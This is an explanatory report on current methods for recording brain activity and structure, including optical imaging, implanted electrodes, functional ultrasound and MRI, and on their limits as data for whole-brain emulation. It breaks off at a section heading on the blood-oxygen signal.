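In 2026 a platform called FlatMux extended voltage recording to greater depths. It takes 150 million samples a second and, according to Rockefeller University's *Novel tool gives researchers a better view of brain wiring*, recorded nearly 200 neurons at once, with a maximum depth of 500 µm. *Optimized two-photon microscopy enables voltage imaging at multiple depths* (Makin, 2026) describes a recording of two layers of mouse cortex in which the deeper layer became active first after a touch to the whiskers. A calcium recording at a few frames a second would probably have missed that order.

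Similar sensor proteins detect chemicals instead of voltage. The dopamine sensor dLight1.2 responds in about 10 milliseconds and resets in about 90. Researchers can combine a green sensor for one chemical with a red sensor for another. These sensors measure neuromodulation directly, but most of the brain's signalling chemicals still have no sensor.

### Recording most of a small brain

The worm *C. elegans* is about 50 µm across, so depth is hardly a problem, but it bends as it crawls, and software has to keep track of every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study that recorded calcium signals from about 150 neurons in the head, half of the animal's total, in about 60 freely moving worms. It sampled the signals 1.7 times a second for 16 minutes per worm. A separate set of coloured labels, called NeuroPAL, lets researchers identify almost every neuron and match a recording to the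 wiring diagram.

Light can also switch neurons on or off if researchers add a gene for a light-sensitive protein, a method called optogenetics. One group stimulated worm neurons one after another while recording the other neurons in the head, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from what the wiring suggested, because some signals travel outside synapses. This is strong evidence that a modeller can predict signals wrongly even with a complete connectome, although worms rely heavily on signals outside synapses and other animals may rely on them less.

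Larval zebrafish are transparent enough for light-sheet microscopy, in which a thin sheet of light sweeps through the brain and a camera records each plane it illuminates. In a version called SCAPE 2.0, a single lens projects a slanted sheet and collects the fluorescence, so neither the fish nor the lens has to move. *Multiscale fluorescence imaging of living samples* reports that SCAPE 2.0 imaged volumes of zebrafish embryos 100 times a second, though with ordinary fluorescent proteins instead of activity indicators.

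The best zebrafish recordings cover about 80% of the brain, more than in any other animal, but imaging a volume doesn't guarantee a usable signal from every neuron in it. Zhong and colleagues imaged most of a larva's brain 3.8 times a second with their two-photon microscope and extracted signals from 4,718 spontaneously active neurons, out of about 100,000 in the whole brain. Voltage recordings in larval zebrafish are approaching tens of thousands of neurons, but so far only for short periods.

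The fruit fly's brain is half the volume of the zebrafish larva's but harder to see through, partly because it contains air-filled tubes. A light-field microscope, which calculates depth from the directions of the incoming light, can record the whole fly brain about 200 times a second, but it can't separate single neurons. Two-photon microscopes can, but they cover a smaller area and usually require researchers to hold the fly's head still. So although the fly has the most complete wiring map of any animal with a brain this size, there is still no matching record of its brain activity.

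Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons of any animal at once, even at calcium-imaging speeds.

### A million neurons in the mouse

The largest recording of single neurons used light beads microscopy, a two-photon method that Demas, Manley and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*. Light beads microscopy scans 30 planes almost simultaneously, whereas an ordinary two-photon microscope scans one plane, refocuses and scans the next.

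A set of mirrors splits each laser pulse into 30 copies. Each copy reaches the brain 6.7 nanoseconds after the one before and focuses at a different depth, with about 16 µm between neighbouring planes. The indicator's glow fades in about the same time, so a photon's arrival time indicates which depth it came from. All 30 copies arrive before the next laser pulse, which follows about 200 nanoseconds after the first. The mirrors also give the deeper copies more power to make up for scattering.

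At 4.7 million laser pulses a second, the microscope records 141 million voxels a second. Demas and colleagues spaced the voxels about 5 µm apart laterally, because their software began to miss neurons at wider spacings. They recorded 1,065,289 neurons 2.2 times a second for nine minutes, in a volume of 5.4 × 6 × 0.5 mm that spanned both halves of the cortex.

That is about 12% of the neurons in the mouse's cortex and 1.5% of those in its whole brain. The recording left out inhibitory neurons because only excitatory ones carried the indicator. The seven-digit count is also inexact, because the software started from the number of neurons anatomists would expect in that volume.

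### Neurons, speed and freedom of movement

| Recording | Neurons at once | Measurements of each per second | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | About 150 | 1.7 | 16 minutes |
| Zebrafish larva, calcium | About 80% of the brain | Typically 1–30 | Minutes to hours |
| Mouse, calcium, light beads | 1,065,289 | 2.2 | 9 minutes |
| Mouse, calcium, light beads | 207,030 | 4.7 | 9 minutes |
| Mouse, calcium, light beads | 70,275 | 6.7 | 9 minutes |
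| Mouse, calcium, down to 2 mm | Up to 44 | 6.2 | Up to 60 minutes |
| Mouse, voltage | Over 300 | 400 | Over 20 minutes |
| Mouse, voltage, FACED 2.0 | 182 | 800 | 27 trials of about 8 seconds |

The million-neuron recording made about 2.3 million measurements a second in total. The voltage recordings made only 90,000 to 150,000 a second, because each voltage measurement needs many more photons. Measuring every neuron in a mouse brain 1,000 times a second would take about 30,000 times as many measurements as the million-neuron recording.

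Sharing a laser among more neurons weakens the signal from each one. A beam that alternates between two cells gives each cell full power half the time, so each produces half the signal. Splitting the beam to illuminate both cells continuously gives each half the power but only a quarter of the signal, because the signal varies with the square of the power. Stronger, less frequent pulses can make up the difference until they saturate the indicator or damage the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis of published datasets in which noise rose steadily as the number of neurons grew from hundreds to thousands, unless the experimenters recorded more slowly.

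For most large recordings in mice, researchers must also fix the head in place while the animal runs on a treadmill, sometimes in a virtual-reality arena. A model fitted only to these data might fail to reproduce neural activity during climbing, fighting or caring for young.

Miniature microscopes allow more natural behaviour but record fewer neurons. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* (Zong, Obenhaus and colleagues, 2022) describes one that weighs under 3 grams, about a tenth of a mouse's weight, and can record over 1,000 neurons at once. Mice wearing it behaved much like mice without it in a variety of tests. The team recorded over 10,000 neurons in one animal by moving the field of view between sessions, but not simultaneously. *A three-photon head-mounted microscope for imaging all layers of visual cortex* (Klioutchnikov, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) describes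 a 2-gram device that can image every layer of the cortex while a mouse explores a lit arena.

### Surgery, added genes and light damage

Zhong and colleagues prepared their mice in a typical way. They cut a hole 3.5 mm wide in the skull, injected a virus carrying the indicator's gene at 6 to 12 sites, sealed the hole with a glass window and glued a metal post to the head. They then waited over two weeks for the mouse to recover and its neurons to make the indicator protein. Mice bred to carry the gene do not need the injections, but they still need the window. The light-beads recordings needed windows 8 mm wide. Larval zebrafish need no surgery. Researchers breed them to carry the gene and hold them still in a soft gel.

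Light gradually destroys the indicator, an effect called photobleaching. In Zhong and colleagues' recording of 182 neurons, brightness fell by about 4% during each eight-second trial but only about 15% over all 27 trials, because it partly recovered between them. Without that recovery, the total loss would have been about two-thirds. Neurons also make new indicator, but they take about a day to replace half of it. Photobleaching usually limits voltage recordings to minutes, while calcium recordings can continue for hours and be repeated over several months.

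Light can also injure the cells by heating them and creating reactive forms of oxygen, which can disturb a neuron before any damage is visible. The safe power depends on how widely the beam spreads it. Demas and colleagues used up to 450 mW, over twice the 200 mW that Brooks and colleagues treat as a reasonable ceiling, and found no heat damage when they examined the tissue afterwards. They attribute this to the large windows and the wide area they scanned. They tested for damage, so they can't rule out that heating changed how the neurons fired.

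Even the longest recordings are short compared with an animal's life. Researchers have recorded a fly's brain activity for up to about 15 hours, though flies can live for 75 days. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse during 14 sessions totalling nearly 20 hours, then mapped the same piece of cortex with electron microscopes.

None of these methods is close to usable on a healthy person. Surgeons would have to replace part of the skull with glass and infect the brain with a virus that carries added genes, for no medical benefit. Voltage-sensitive dyes need no added genes because they are small molecules that settle in cell membranes by themselves, and they respond in under a millisecond. But they stain every kind of cell, which makes single neurons hard to separate, and they still require an opening in the skull. Three-photon microscopes can image through a mouse's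 intact skull to a depth of 500 µm, according to *Window into the Brain*, but the human skull is several millimetres thick.

Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording human neurons grown in a dish instead. Such recordings could show how human cell types behave, which would help with a model's general rules, but they contain no information about the activity of a particular person's brain.

### Reaching deeper

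Researchers can reach deep neurons by removing the tissue above them. With two-photon microscopes, they had to cut away part of the cortex to see stem cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. *Three-photon imaging of hippocampal neurogenesis through the intact mouse brain* reports following the same kind of cells at depths of up to 1.8 mm with the cortex in place. This is a large advantage for emulation, since the model has to reproduce the cortex too.

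Aiming the light more selectively also helps. In *Deep two-photon voltage imaging with adaptive excitation*, Zhao, Hebert and colleagues (2024) switched the laser on only when it crossed the chosen neurons. The saved power let them record voltage in two planes, down to 500 to 630 µm, in awake mice. This works best when the neurons of interest are sparse, because recording every neuron leaves little space to skip.

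Adaptive optics shapes the beam in advance to cancel the distortion that tissue adds, which sharpens the focus and strengthens the signal. Cloves and Margrie (2024), in *In vivo dual-plane 3-photon microscopy*, combined adaptive optics with three-photon excitation to record single neurons in two planes up to 600 µm apart. However, the correction can't recover most of the light that scatters on the way down.

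Making living tissue more transparent would reduce scattering. Rahman and colleagues put the depth limit of three-photon imaging at about eight attenuation lengths in densely labelled tissue, and their blood-vessel images imply an attenuation length of roughly 0.3 mm. A clearing agent would have to double that length for imaging to reach 5 mm, near the bottom of a mouse brain, and increase it about 18-fold for imaging to reach the middle of a human brain. The agent would also have to spread through the whole brain without changing how the neurons fire.

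Even then, the recording would be slow. At eight attenuation lengths, each pulse has to enter the brain with about 3,000 times the energy needed at the focus. If the average power stays at 100 mW, the laser can fire only about 17,000 such pulses a second. With one pulse per measurement, it could measure 17 neurons 1,000 times a second, or 17,000 neurons once a second.

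## Electrode and ultrasound recordings that need skull surgery

Almost all recordings of single neurons in living people come from patients. Some needed brain surgery anyway, for epilepsy, a tumour or a movement disorder, and let researchers record during the operation. Others are paralysed and volunteered for an implant that might let them control a computer.

Surgeons therefore place most electrodes according to medical need. The patients in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* were receiving deep brain stimulators, and their surgeons chose every entry point for clinical reasons alone. In *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023) inserted probes into tissue that surgeons were about to remove because of epilepsy or a tumour. Such tissue may not behave like healthy cortex, and researchers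 can record from it in only one session. Long-term implants allow years of recording, but mostly from the motor cortex of people with spinal injuries or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. The recordings miss most of the brain and include almost no healthy people.

### Electrodes on the brain's surface

Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that rest on the brain without entering it, either under or on top of the dura, the brain's tough outer membrane. Clinical grids often space their electrodes about a centimetre apart, and research arrays a millimetre or less. The electronics can take a measurement every millisecond, so speed does not limit ECoG as a source of data for emulation.

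Surface electrodes are poor at telling neurons apart. An electrode can pick out a neuron's spikes only within about 130 µm, and the outermost layer of human cortex, which contains very few cell bodies, is thicker than that. Surface electrodes therefore rarely detect single spikes and mostly detect the combined electrical activity of thousands of neurons, which is large enough to measure when many of them are active together. At the density of the human cortex sample mapped in 2024, about 40,000 neurons lie beneath each square millimetre of surface.

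Electrodes on the brain's surface pick up only weak signals from deeper tissue. The voltage from a small patch of active cortex falls roughly with the square of its distance from the electrode, so a patch 20 mm down contributes about a hundredth as much as an identical patch 2 mm down. Around two-thirds of the human cortex lies in folds that an electrode sheet laid over the brain doesn't touch.

In *New thin-film surface electrode array enables brain mapping with high spatial acuity*, Konerding, Froriep and colleagues (2018) compared surface and penetrating electrodes directly. They laid a grid of surface electrodes with openings over the auditory cortex of guinea pigs and pushed penetrating electrodes through the openings. It took a stronger stimulus to produce a response in the surface electrodes than in the penetrating ones, but the grid still mapped how preferred pitch changes across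 the cortex, at about 0.7 mm per octave.

Leonard and colleagues found that, in people, spiking in every layer of the cortex helped predict the high-frequency part of the surface signal. ECoG therefore carries some information about the cortex's full thickness. That makes it useful for testing an emulation, since the model's summed activity should match the recording. It is much less useful for building one, because a vast number of firing patterns would produce the same sum.

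Engineers have recently made surface arrays much denser. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* (2025) describes the densest, a wireless chip called BISC. BISC is 50 µm thick, sits under the dura, and has 65,536 electrodes, of which it can read any 1,024 at once. Its developers recorded for up to two weeks in pigs and up to two months in monkeys.

Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 array has 1,024 electrodes. Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients* describes a pilot study of the array in five people during neurosurgery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since cleared the array for up to 30 days of use. Mount Sinai's *Using a Brain-Computer Interface Device for Postoperative Brain Mapping and Testing* (2026) reports the first implantation under that clearance, in a 38-year-old woman.

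Another design needs less surgery. In *Guidewire-driven deployment of high density ECoG arrays for large area brain-computer interface* (2025), engineers folded a film with 256 electrodes, pulled it through millimetre-sized holes in the skull and unfolded it on the dura. The unfolded film covers 4 cm², which works out to one electrode every 1.25 mm.

Denser electrode arrays produce sharper maps, but only up to a point. Activity half a millimetre below the surface spreads over a patch about half a millimetre wide by the time it reaches the electrodes, so electrodes much closer together than that record nearly identical signals.

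### Electrodes inside the cortex

Only electrodes that enter the tissue reliably resolve single neurons in people. The design that has been used the longest is the Utah array, a set of stiff silicon needles. *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces* describes a typical one, 4 mm on each side with 96 working needles 1.5 mm long. The tips all end at about the same depth, so the array samples one thin layer of neurons. Utah arrays have worked for years in some people, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the arrays often yield well under 150 separable neurons.

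A Neuropixels probe samples the cortex from top to bottom. The version used in the speech-production study is 10 mm long and 70 µm wide, and can read 384 of its 960 recording sites at once. In a 2022 study described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Jason Chung and colleagues recorded 596 neurons in eight surgical patients. A single insertion yielded up to about 100 neurons at once, and recordings usually lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The brain moves with every heartbeat and breath, and the probes yielded fewer neurons when it moved more.

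In another eight-person study, Leonard and colleagues recorded 685 neurons at nine sites, with 37 to 117 neurons per site, while the patients listened to sentences for 8.3 minutes. At each site, one kind of speech feature, such as pitch or a class of consonants, accounted for the largest share of the neurons' responses, but many neurons responded to other features. A surface electrode above the site would have blended the neurons' signals.

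The same study also shows that a neuron's firing is hard to predict from the stimulus alone. The team built a statistical model of each neuron using 44 features of the speech. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.18 and never exceeded 0.55. Squaring these correlations shows that the model explained about 3% of the variation in firing for a neuron with the average correlation, and at most about 30% for any neuron. Much of the rest presumably depended on noise and on the activity of other neurons, most of which the probe couldn't detect.

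Until recently, only a few American hospitals had made such recordings. *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow* (Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings made in Britain from six patients having a shunt fitted to drain fluid from the brain. The recording added 30 minutes to each operation and caused no adverse events. The yield rose to 146 neurons as the team solved technical problems. Shunt operations could supply recordings from people without epilepsy or tumours, though these patients aren't healthy either.

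Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the motor cortex. It works wirelessly, so people can use it at home during ordinary activities. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) estimates that the electrodes produce 2 to 25 megabits of raw data a second, while the compressed signal that leaves the head is a few hundred kilobits a second. The compressed signal is enough to move a cursor, but the discarded detail would probably be useful for emulation, because the exact shapes of spikes help to tell neighbouring neurons apart.

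In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). More than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far. The implant is still investigational, and Neuralink has not announced the trial's size or length (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

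| Device | Where it records | Channels at once | Resolves single neurons? | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISC | Surface | 1,024 of 65,536 | Rarely, if at all | Up to two months, in monkeys |
| Layer 7 | Surface | 1,024 per array | Rarely, if at all | Up to 30 days allowed in people |
| Utah array | Up to 1.5 mm deep | About 96 per array | Yes, often well under 150 | Years |
| Neuropixels | Full depth of the cortex | 384 per probe | Yes, about 100 | 10–20 minutes in people |
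| Neuralink N1 | Motor cortex | 1,024 | Yes | Months to years |

### One neuron in 86 million

Suppose an implant recorded 1,000 human neurons at once, ten times as many as a good Neuropixels insertion. Its share of the brain would be

1,000 / 86,000,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸

or one neuron in 86 million. Recording the whole brain would take 86 million such implants. Recording 1,000 new neurons every 20 minutes, day and night, would take about 3,300 years, and even then nobody would have recorded neurons from different sessions together.

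Past progress gives little reason to expect electrodes to close this gap soon. Marblestone and colleagues noted in 2013 that the number of neurons recorded at once with wired electrodes had doubled every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 1,000 neurons to the human brain's 86 billion would take about 26 doublings, or 185 years. The increase since 2008, from a few hundred neurons to several thousand in animals, suggests a doubling time nearer five years. At that rate, it would still take about 130 years.

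Longer probes reach deeper but don't add much coverage. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes a Neuropixels probe for monkeys with a 45 mm shank, long enough to reach the middle of a human brain. The shank has 4,416 recording sites, but the probe can read only 384 at a time. Even if it could detect every neuron within 130 µm along its whole length, it would cover about 2.4 mm³, or one part in 500,000 of a human brain.

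Low coverage is a particular problem for fitting a model. The equation for a model neuron includes a term for every neuron that sends it signals. A cortical neuron receives thousands of synapses, but a probe that records 100 of its neighbours picks up only a few of the cells that form them. The modeller knows the neuron's output but hardly any of its input, so many sets of connection weights would fit the data equally well.

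Recordings of a thousand neurons can still help researchers find general rules. Human recordings can show where rules learned in small animals fail. For instance, researchers can check whether a type of neuron fires at similar rates in mice and people. This requires a good sample of each type, which is far easier to get than recordings of every neuron.

Brain surgery also provides living human tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments on slices of this tissue that researchers kept alive. The researchers use patch clamping, in which they seal a fine glass pipette onto one neuron, inject a known current and measure the voltage. This directly measures several unknowns in the model neuron, including its resting voltage, firing threshold and recovery speed. Recording from two connected neurons can also show how strong their connection is. But slicing cuts many of the axons that carried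 signals into the tissue, so the slice can't show how its neurons behaved in the person's brain.

Implanted electrodes can stimulate neurons as well as record from them, which is useful because passive recordings often aren't enough to determine a model's parameters. But the current activates many neurons around the electrode's tip. Researchers can use light to stimulate chosen single neurons in animals, but nobody can yet stimulate neurons that selectively in a living person.

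### Functional ultrasound

Ultrasound reaches much deeper than light or a surface electrode, but functional ultrasound measures neural activity only indirectly, through changes in blood flow. The scanner sends flat, unfocused pulses through the brain and can form up to about 20,000 images a second. Software removes the echoes of still tissue and keeps those of moving blood. The strength of the remaining signal shows how much blood is flowing through each spot, which increases when nearby neurons become active. According to *Emerging imaging methods to study whole-brain function in rodent models*, the fast imaging can raise the signal-to-noise ratio more than 50-fold, enough to detect changes in small arterioles. Émilie Macé and colleagues first used the method to detect brain activity in 2011, when they moved the whiskers of anaesthetised rats and watched the matching part of the cortex respond.

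*Mobile human brain imaging using functional ultrasound* (Soloukey, Verhoef and colleagues, 2025) reports a resolution of about 0.2 mm and an imaging depth of about 5 cm. The team combined rapid scans into four images a second. A cube of human cortex 0.2 mm on each side contains about 130 neurons. At 15 MHz, a cube one wavelength (0.1 mm) on each side would contain about 16. Faster imaging would not show when neurons spike, because the blood responds a second or more after the neurons.

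The team worked with two men in their thirties who had plastic implants in place of part of the skull, one after an accident and the other after surgery for a brain tumour. Each wore a 3D-printed helmet that held the ultrasound probe over the area of cortex that controls the lips. When the men pouted or someone brushed their lips, the expected area became active. In the first man, this area overlapped with the one functional MRI had shown. The team found the same slice of his brain again after 13 and 21 months and recorded while he walked, which an MRI scanner doesn't allow. The second man took part in two sessions before he died when his tumour returned.

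Almost all of the evidence in this study therefore comes from one man with a severe brain injury, and each recording covered a single flat slice. It shows that the method is stable and portable but gives little indication of how well it would work across a whole brain. An earlier human study by Claire Rabut and colleagues, which Soloukey and colleagues describe, also used one person with a skull injury. Surgeons had fitted a thinned plastic window, through which the team detected activity linked to playing a video game and the guitar.

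Research on monkeys gives a better idea of how much information the blood signal carries. In 2023 Whitney Griggs and colleagues reported that two rhesus monkeys could choose among up to eight directions using only functional ultrasound images of a brain area that helps plan movements. A choice among eight directions conveys three bits, which could be very useful to a paralysed person but is a tiny fraction of the information in the activity of the neurons imaged.

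### Why ultrasound needs a window in the skull

*Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* puts the share of ultrasound that the skull blocks at about 90%. The loss depends strongly on frequency. With the figures for brain and bone given earlier, sound that passes once through 5 mm of bone loses

loss in decibels ≈ 11 × frequency in MHz

At 1 MHz, the loss through the skull is 11 decibels, or about 92% of the power, which agrees with the review. But the wavelength is then 1.5 mm, much too coarse for fine images. At 15 MHz the loss is 165 decibels, and almost no sound gets through. Bone also reflects and bends sound (*A Skull-Removed Chronic Cranial Window for Ultrasound and Photoacoustic Imaging*), so the sound that does get through gives a distorted image.

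The review therefore describes a trade-off between leaving the skull intact, resolving fine detail and imaging in real time. Human studies have mostly avoided bone by imaging during open-skull surgery, through implants in people who have lost part of the skull, or through the soft gaps in a newborn's skull. None of these approaches gives access to a healthy adult's brain.

A better window in the skull could improve ultrasound imaging. In *Microscale acoustic metamaterials as conformal sonotransparent skull prostheses* (2023), Kim, Rabut and colleagues replaced part of the skull in mice with a stiff, finely patterned material that lets ultrasound through, and the images stayed good for over four months. A person would still need surgery to get such a window. Another option in the review, injecting gas-filled microbubbles into the blood, strengthens the echoes but doesn't make the neurons'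 signal any faster.

### Gas vesicles and neural dust

Gas vesicles are hollow protein shells that some microbes make to float. The gas inside reflects sound strongly, so cells that carry the genes for these shells show up on ultrasound. Calcium-sensitive versions would let ultrasound detect neural activity without relying on blood.

The gas vesicle takes seconds to respond, far longer than the calcium indicators used with light, and it doesn't shorten the sound's wavelength. At 15 MHz, a cube one wavelength wide contains about 16 human cortical neurons, or around 90 in a mouse, and the scanner would record them as a single signal. Researchers could record single cells by adding the genes to only one human neuron in 100, but they would then miss the other 99. At 100 MHz the wavelength is short enough to separate neighbouring neurons, but the sound reaches only the outer part of a human brain.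 Even a much faster gas vesicle would therefore improve deep recordings of small groups of cells more than it would help to record every cell. Using it would also require transferring genes into human neurons.

Neural dust avoids the resolution limit by putting a sensor next to the neurons. Each sensor, called a "mote", contains an electrode and a crystal that turns ultrasound into electric power. The voltage at the electrode changes how the crystal reflects the sound, and a receiver detects that change in the echo. In 2016 Dongjin Seo and colleagues recorded from a nerve and a muscle in rats with a mote about 3 mm long.

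Zanichelli and colleagues think no foreseeable technology will record every neuron in a mouse brain at once, with neural dust as the one speculative exception. The size required shows how speculative it is. If motes may take up 1% of a human brain and each records 100 neurons, 860 million motes have to fit into 12 cm³, so each can be at most 24 µm wide. At three neurons per mote, which is about what electrode sites achieve in practice, the limit falls to 7.5 µm, roughly the width of a red blood cell. The 2016 device had more than 100,000 times the volume of a 24 µm mote, and a mote much smaller than the ultrasound's wavelength would capture little power.

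Heat is a problem too. Marblestone and colleagues concluded that tiny wireless sensors would become viable only with much more efficient electronics. The 2026 comparison of wireless implants suggests that BISC uses less than 10 picojoules per bit, compared with about 100 for the radio tags in the 2013 calculation. But sending one bit per neuron per millisecond from a human brain at 10 picojoules per bit would still take 860 watts. By the 2013 formula, a human brain can shed only about 100 watts without warming by more than 2 °C. A further ninefold improvement is plausible, so power may be a smaller obstacle than making the sensors and placing hundreds of millions of them without destroying the tissue.

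### Infection, scarring and lost signals

The best safety record for penetrating electrodes comes from BrainGate, an American research programme that tests Utah arrays in paralysed people. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) summarises its results for 14 participants, implanted for an average of 872 days. Investigators attributed 68 adverse events to the device, or about two per person per year, and classed six as serious. About half of the 68 were irritation or other skin changes around the incision or the socket where a cable passes through the scalp. No one needed hospital treatment, intravenous antibiotics or removal of the implant because of a device-related infection inside the skull. Two people with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when they were not receiving their preventive medication as planned.

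These figures are reassuring for someone who cannot otherwise communicate, but would be less so for a healthy volunteer with nothing to gain from the implant. Fourteen people are also too few to reveal rare but severe complications.

Xing and colleagues argue that surface arrays have different but not necessarily smaller risks. Doctors who place surface grids in epilepsy patients report infections, bleeding and leaks of the fluid around the brain. But some surface implants have lasted a long time. One person with a spinal cord injury could still use theirs at home after five years. A woman in Utrecht used hers for almost seven years, and for more than three years it was her only way to start a conversation. She gave it up after seven and a half years because she could no longer control it reliably, though her doctors found no technical fault.

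Electrodes can also lose their signal without harming the patient. In Neuralink's first participant, some of the threads pulled out of the brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that 80 to 85% of that person's electrodes stopped working, and that Elon Musk said about 400 of 1,024 were working in the second participant. The company rewrote its software to keep the first implant useful. According to a wire story carried by Radio USA, Neuralink claims to have had no serious device-related adverse events, so it evidently doesn't count the lost threads as one. For an emulation project, losing most of the electrodes would be a serious failure, because software can't recover the activity of neurons that the electrodes no longer record.

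Over longer periods, scar tissue forms around an implant and the electrodes wear out. Xing and colleagues describe an examination of 980 electrodes, removed from three people after about two and a half to six years, that found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips. Scarring also makes removal risky. According to *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces*, brain tissue can stick to a long-term implant, then tear and bleed when a surgeon takes it out, and there is still no agreed procedure for removal.

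## MRI of living and preserved brains

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can cover a whole living human brain without surgery or genetic modification. But each voxel averages over hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the usual measure of activity is a slow change in the blood.

### How a scanner locates a signal

Hydrogen nuclei in an MRI scanner emit radio waves at a frequency proportional to the magnetic field's strength, about 43 MHz per tesla. In a uniform field, every nucleus would emit at the same frequency, so the signal would not show where in the head it came from. The scanner therefore adds a gradient, a weaker field that increases steadily from one side of the head to the other, so that frequency depends on position. It repeats this with gradients in different directions, and a computer converts the combined signals into an image.

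Feinberg, Beckett and colleagues (2023), in *Next-generation MRI scanner*, describe a 7-tesla machine whose gradient coil reaches 200 millitesla per metre. At that gradient, the field differs by 0.1 millitesla between two points half a millimetre apart, so the resonance frequency of hydrogen nuclei differs by about 4,300 cycles a second.

The signal fades within tens of milliseconds, and a finer image takes longer to read out. For functional images with 0.5 mm voxels, the new coil could centre its readout 23 milliseconds after the radio pulse. A standard coil would have needed 45 milliseconds and lost about 40% of the signal. Rapidly changing magnetic fields make nerves in the face and torso fire, which limits how fast engineers can switch the gradients.

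### Anatomy

Water in grey matter, white matter and fluid loses its signal at different rates, which gives an anatomical scan its contrast. Stronger magnets produce more signal, which researchers can use to make voxels smaller.

The 11.7-tesla Iseult scanner in France has a 132-ton magnet, the strongest yet used on people. *In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult 11.7-T MRI* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) reports 90-minute scanning sessions with 20 healthy volunteers. The scanner imaged a whole brain with 0.55 mm voxels in 13 minutes, and single slices with 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 mm voxels in about five. Tests of balance, attention and chromosome damage showed no sign of harm. But head movement, which a stronger magnet does not prevent, spoiled about two-thirds of the high-resolution scans.

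Weaker magnets have produced finer images of whole brains. *Whole-brain meso-vein imaging in living humans using fast 7-T MRI* (Gulban, Stirnberg and colleagues, 2026) mapped veins with 0.35 mm voxels in under seven minutes. According to *GOUHFI* (2025), the Human Brain Atlas project combined 11 scans of one person, each with 0.4 mm voxels, into a single image with 0.25 mm voxels.

These images show the size and shape of brain regions and, in places, the layers of the cortex. They are very far from showing wiring. A voxel 0.5 mm on each side is 50,000 times as wide as a 10 nm voxel, so it covers

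50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

of them. Three whole fruit fly brains would fit into the same space.

### Following fibres through white matter

Diffusion MRI infers the direction of axons from the movement of water, which drifts more easily along a bundle of fibres than across it. The scanner applies a gradient pulse that marks each molecule's position, then a second pulse that cancels the mark if the molecule hasn't moved. Molecules that have moved lose some of their signal. In the simplest case, the remaining signal is

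S = S₀ e^(−bD)

where D describes how freely water moves in the direction of the gradient, and b depends on the strength and timing of the pulses. With b at 1,000 seconds per square millimetre, freely moving water keeps 10% of its signal. If membranes cut D to a quarter in some direction, 56% remains. Measuring many directions shows which way the fibres in a voxel mostly run.

Tractography software then starts at a chosen point and steps from voxel to voxel along these directions. This works well where the fibres are parallel, but where they cross or fan out, different arrangements can give nearly identical signals. *A Deep RL based Framework for Targeted White Matter Tractography* (2026) describes how the two main types of software fail there. Deterministic programs follow only the most likely direction and miss branches, while probabilistic programs try several directions and tend to produce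 false connections.

The results of fiber tracking with diffusion MRI are difficult to check because nobody has a complete map of the true pathways in a living person. In animals, researchers can inject a tracer, a substance that neurons carry along their axons, and see where it ends up. Gutierrez, Skibbe and colleagues used tracers as the reference for tuning and testing their software in *Optimization and Validation of Diffusion MRI-based Fiber Tracking with Neural Tracer Data* (2019).

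Klaus Maier-Hein and colleagues simulated a scan of a brain whose pathways were known and invited other laboratories to reconstruct the fibres. Twenty groups sent in 96 attempts. Most of the programs found around 90% of the true bundles, at least in part, but they also produced many more false bundles than true ones. About half of the false bundles turned up repeatedly across groups, so agreement between laboratories is weak evidence that a bundle is real. The review *Diffusion MRI with Machine Learning* (2024) cites the preprint, "Tractography-based connectomes are dominated by false-positive connections".

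*Tract orientation mapping for bundle-specific tractography* (2018) argues that the only safe way to avoid false positives is to pick out tracts that anatomists already know well. Diffusion MRI is therefore useful for measuring how a major tract runs in a particular person, but it is poor at discovering unexpected connections, which an emulation of that person would also need.

Better scanners reduce the problem. Feinberg and colleagues detected up to 4.5 times as many places where a third group of fibres crosses two others. *Submillimeter diffusion MRI using an in-plane segmented 3D multi-slab acquisition and denoiser-regularized* reports scans of living people with voxels of 0.53 to 0.65 mm, and the results closely matched earlier scans of dead tissue at 0.5 mm. Still, a 0.53 mm voxel could hold about 280,000 parallel fibres if each were a micrometre wide.

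The Connectome 2.0 scanner in Massachusetts has gradients of 500 millitesla per metre, roughly ten times those of most hospital scanners. Ramos-Llordén, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-high gradient connectomics and microstructure MRI scanner for imaging of human brain*, report that it can be used to estimate the sizes of cells and axons down to nearly a micrometre. These estimates depend on a mathematical model of the tissue and describe the population of axons in a voxel, since the scanner doesn't image individual axons. Thicker axons carry spikes faster, so the estimates could help a modeller set the signal delays between distant regions. But diffusion MRI doesn't show synapses or which way signals travel along a bundle, so the scanner can't produce a connectome.

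### The blood-oxygen signal

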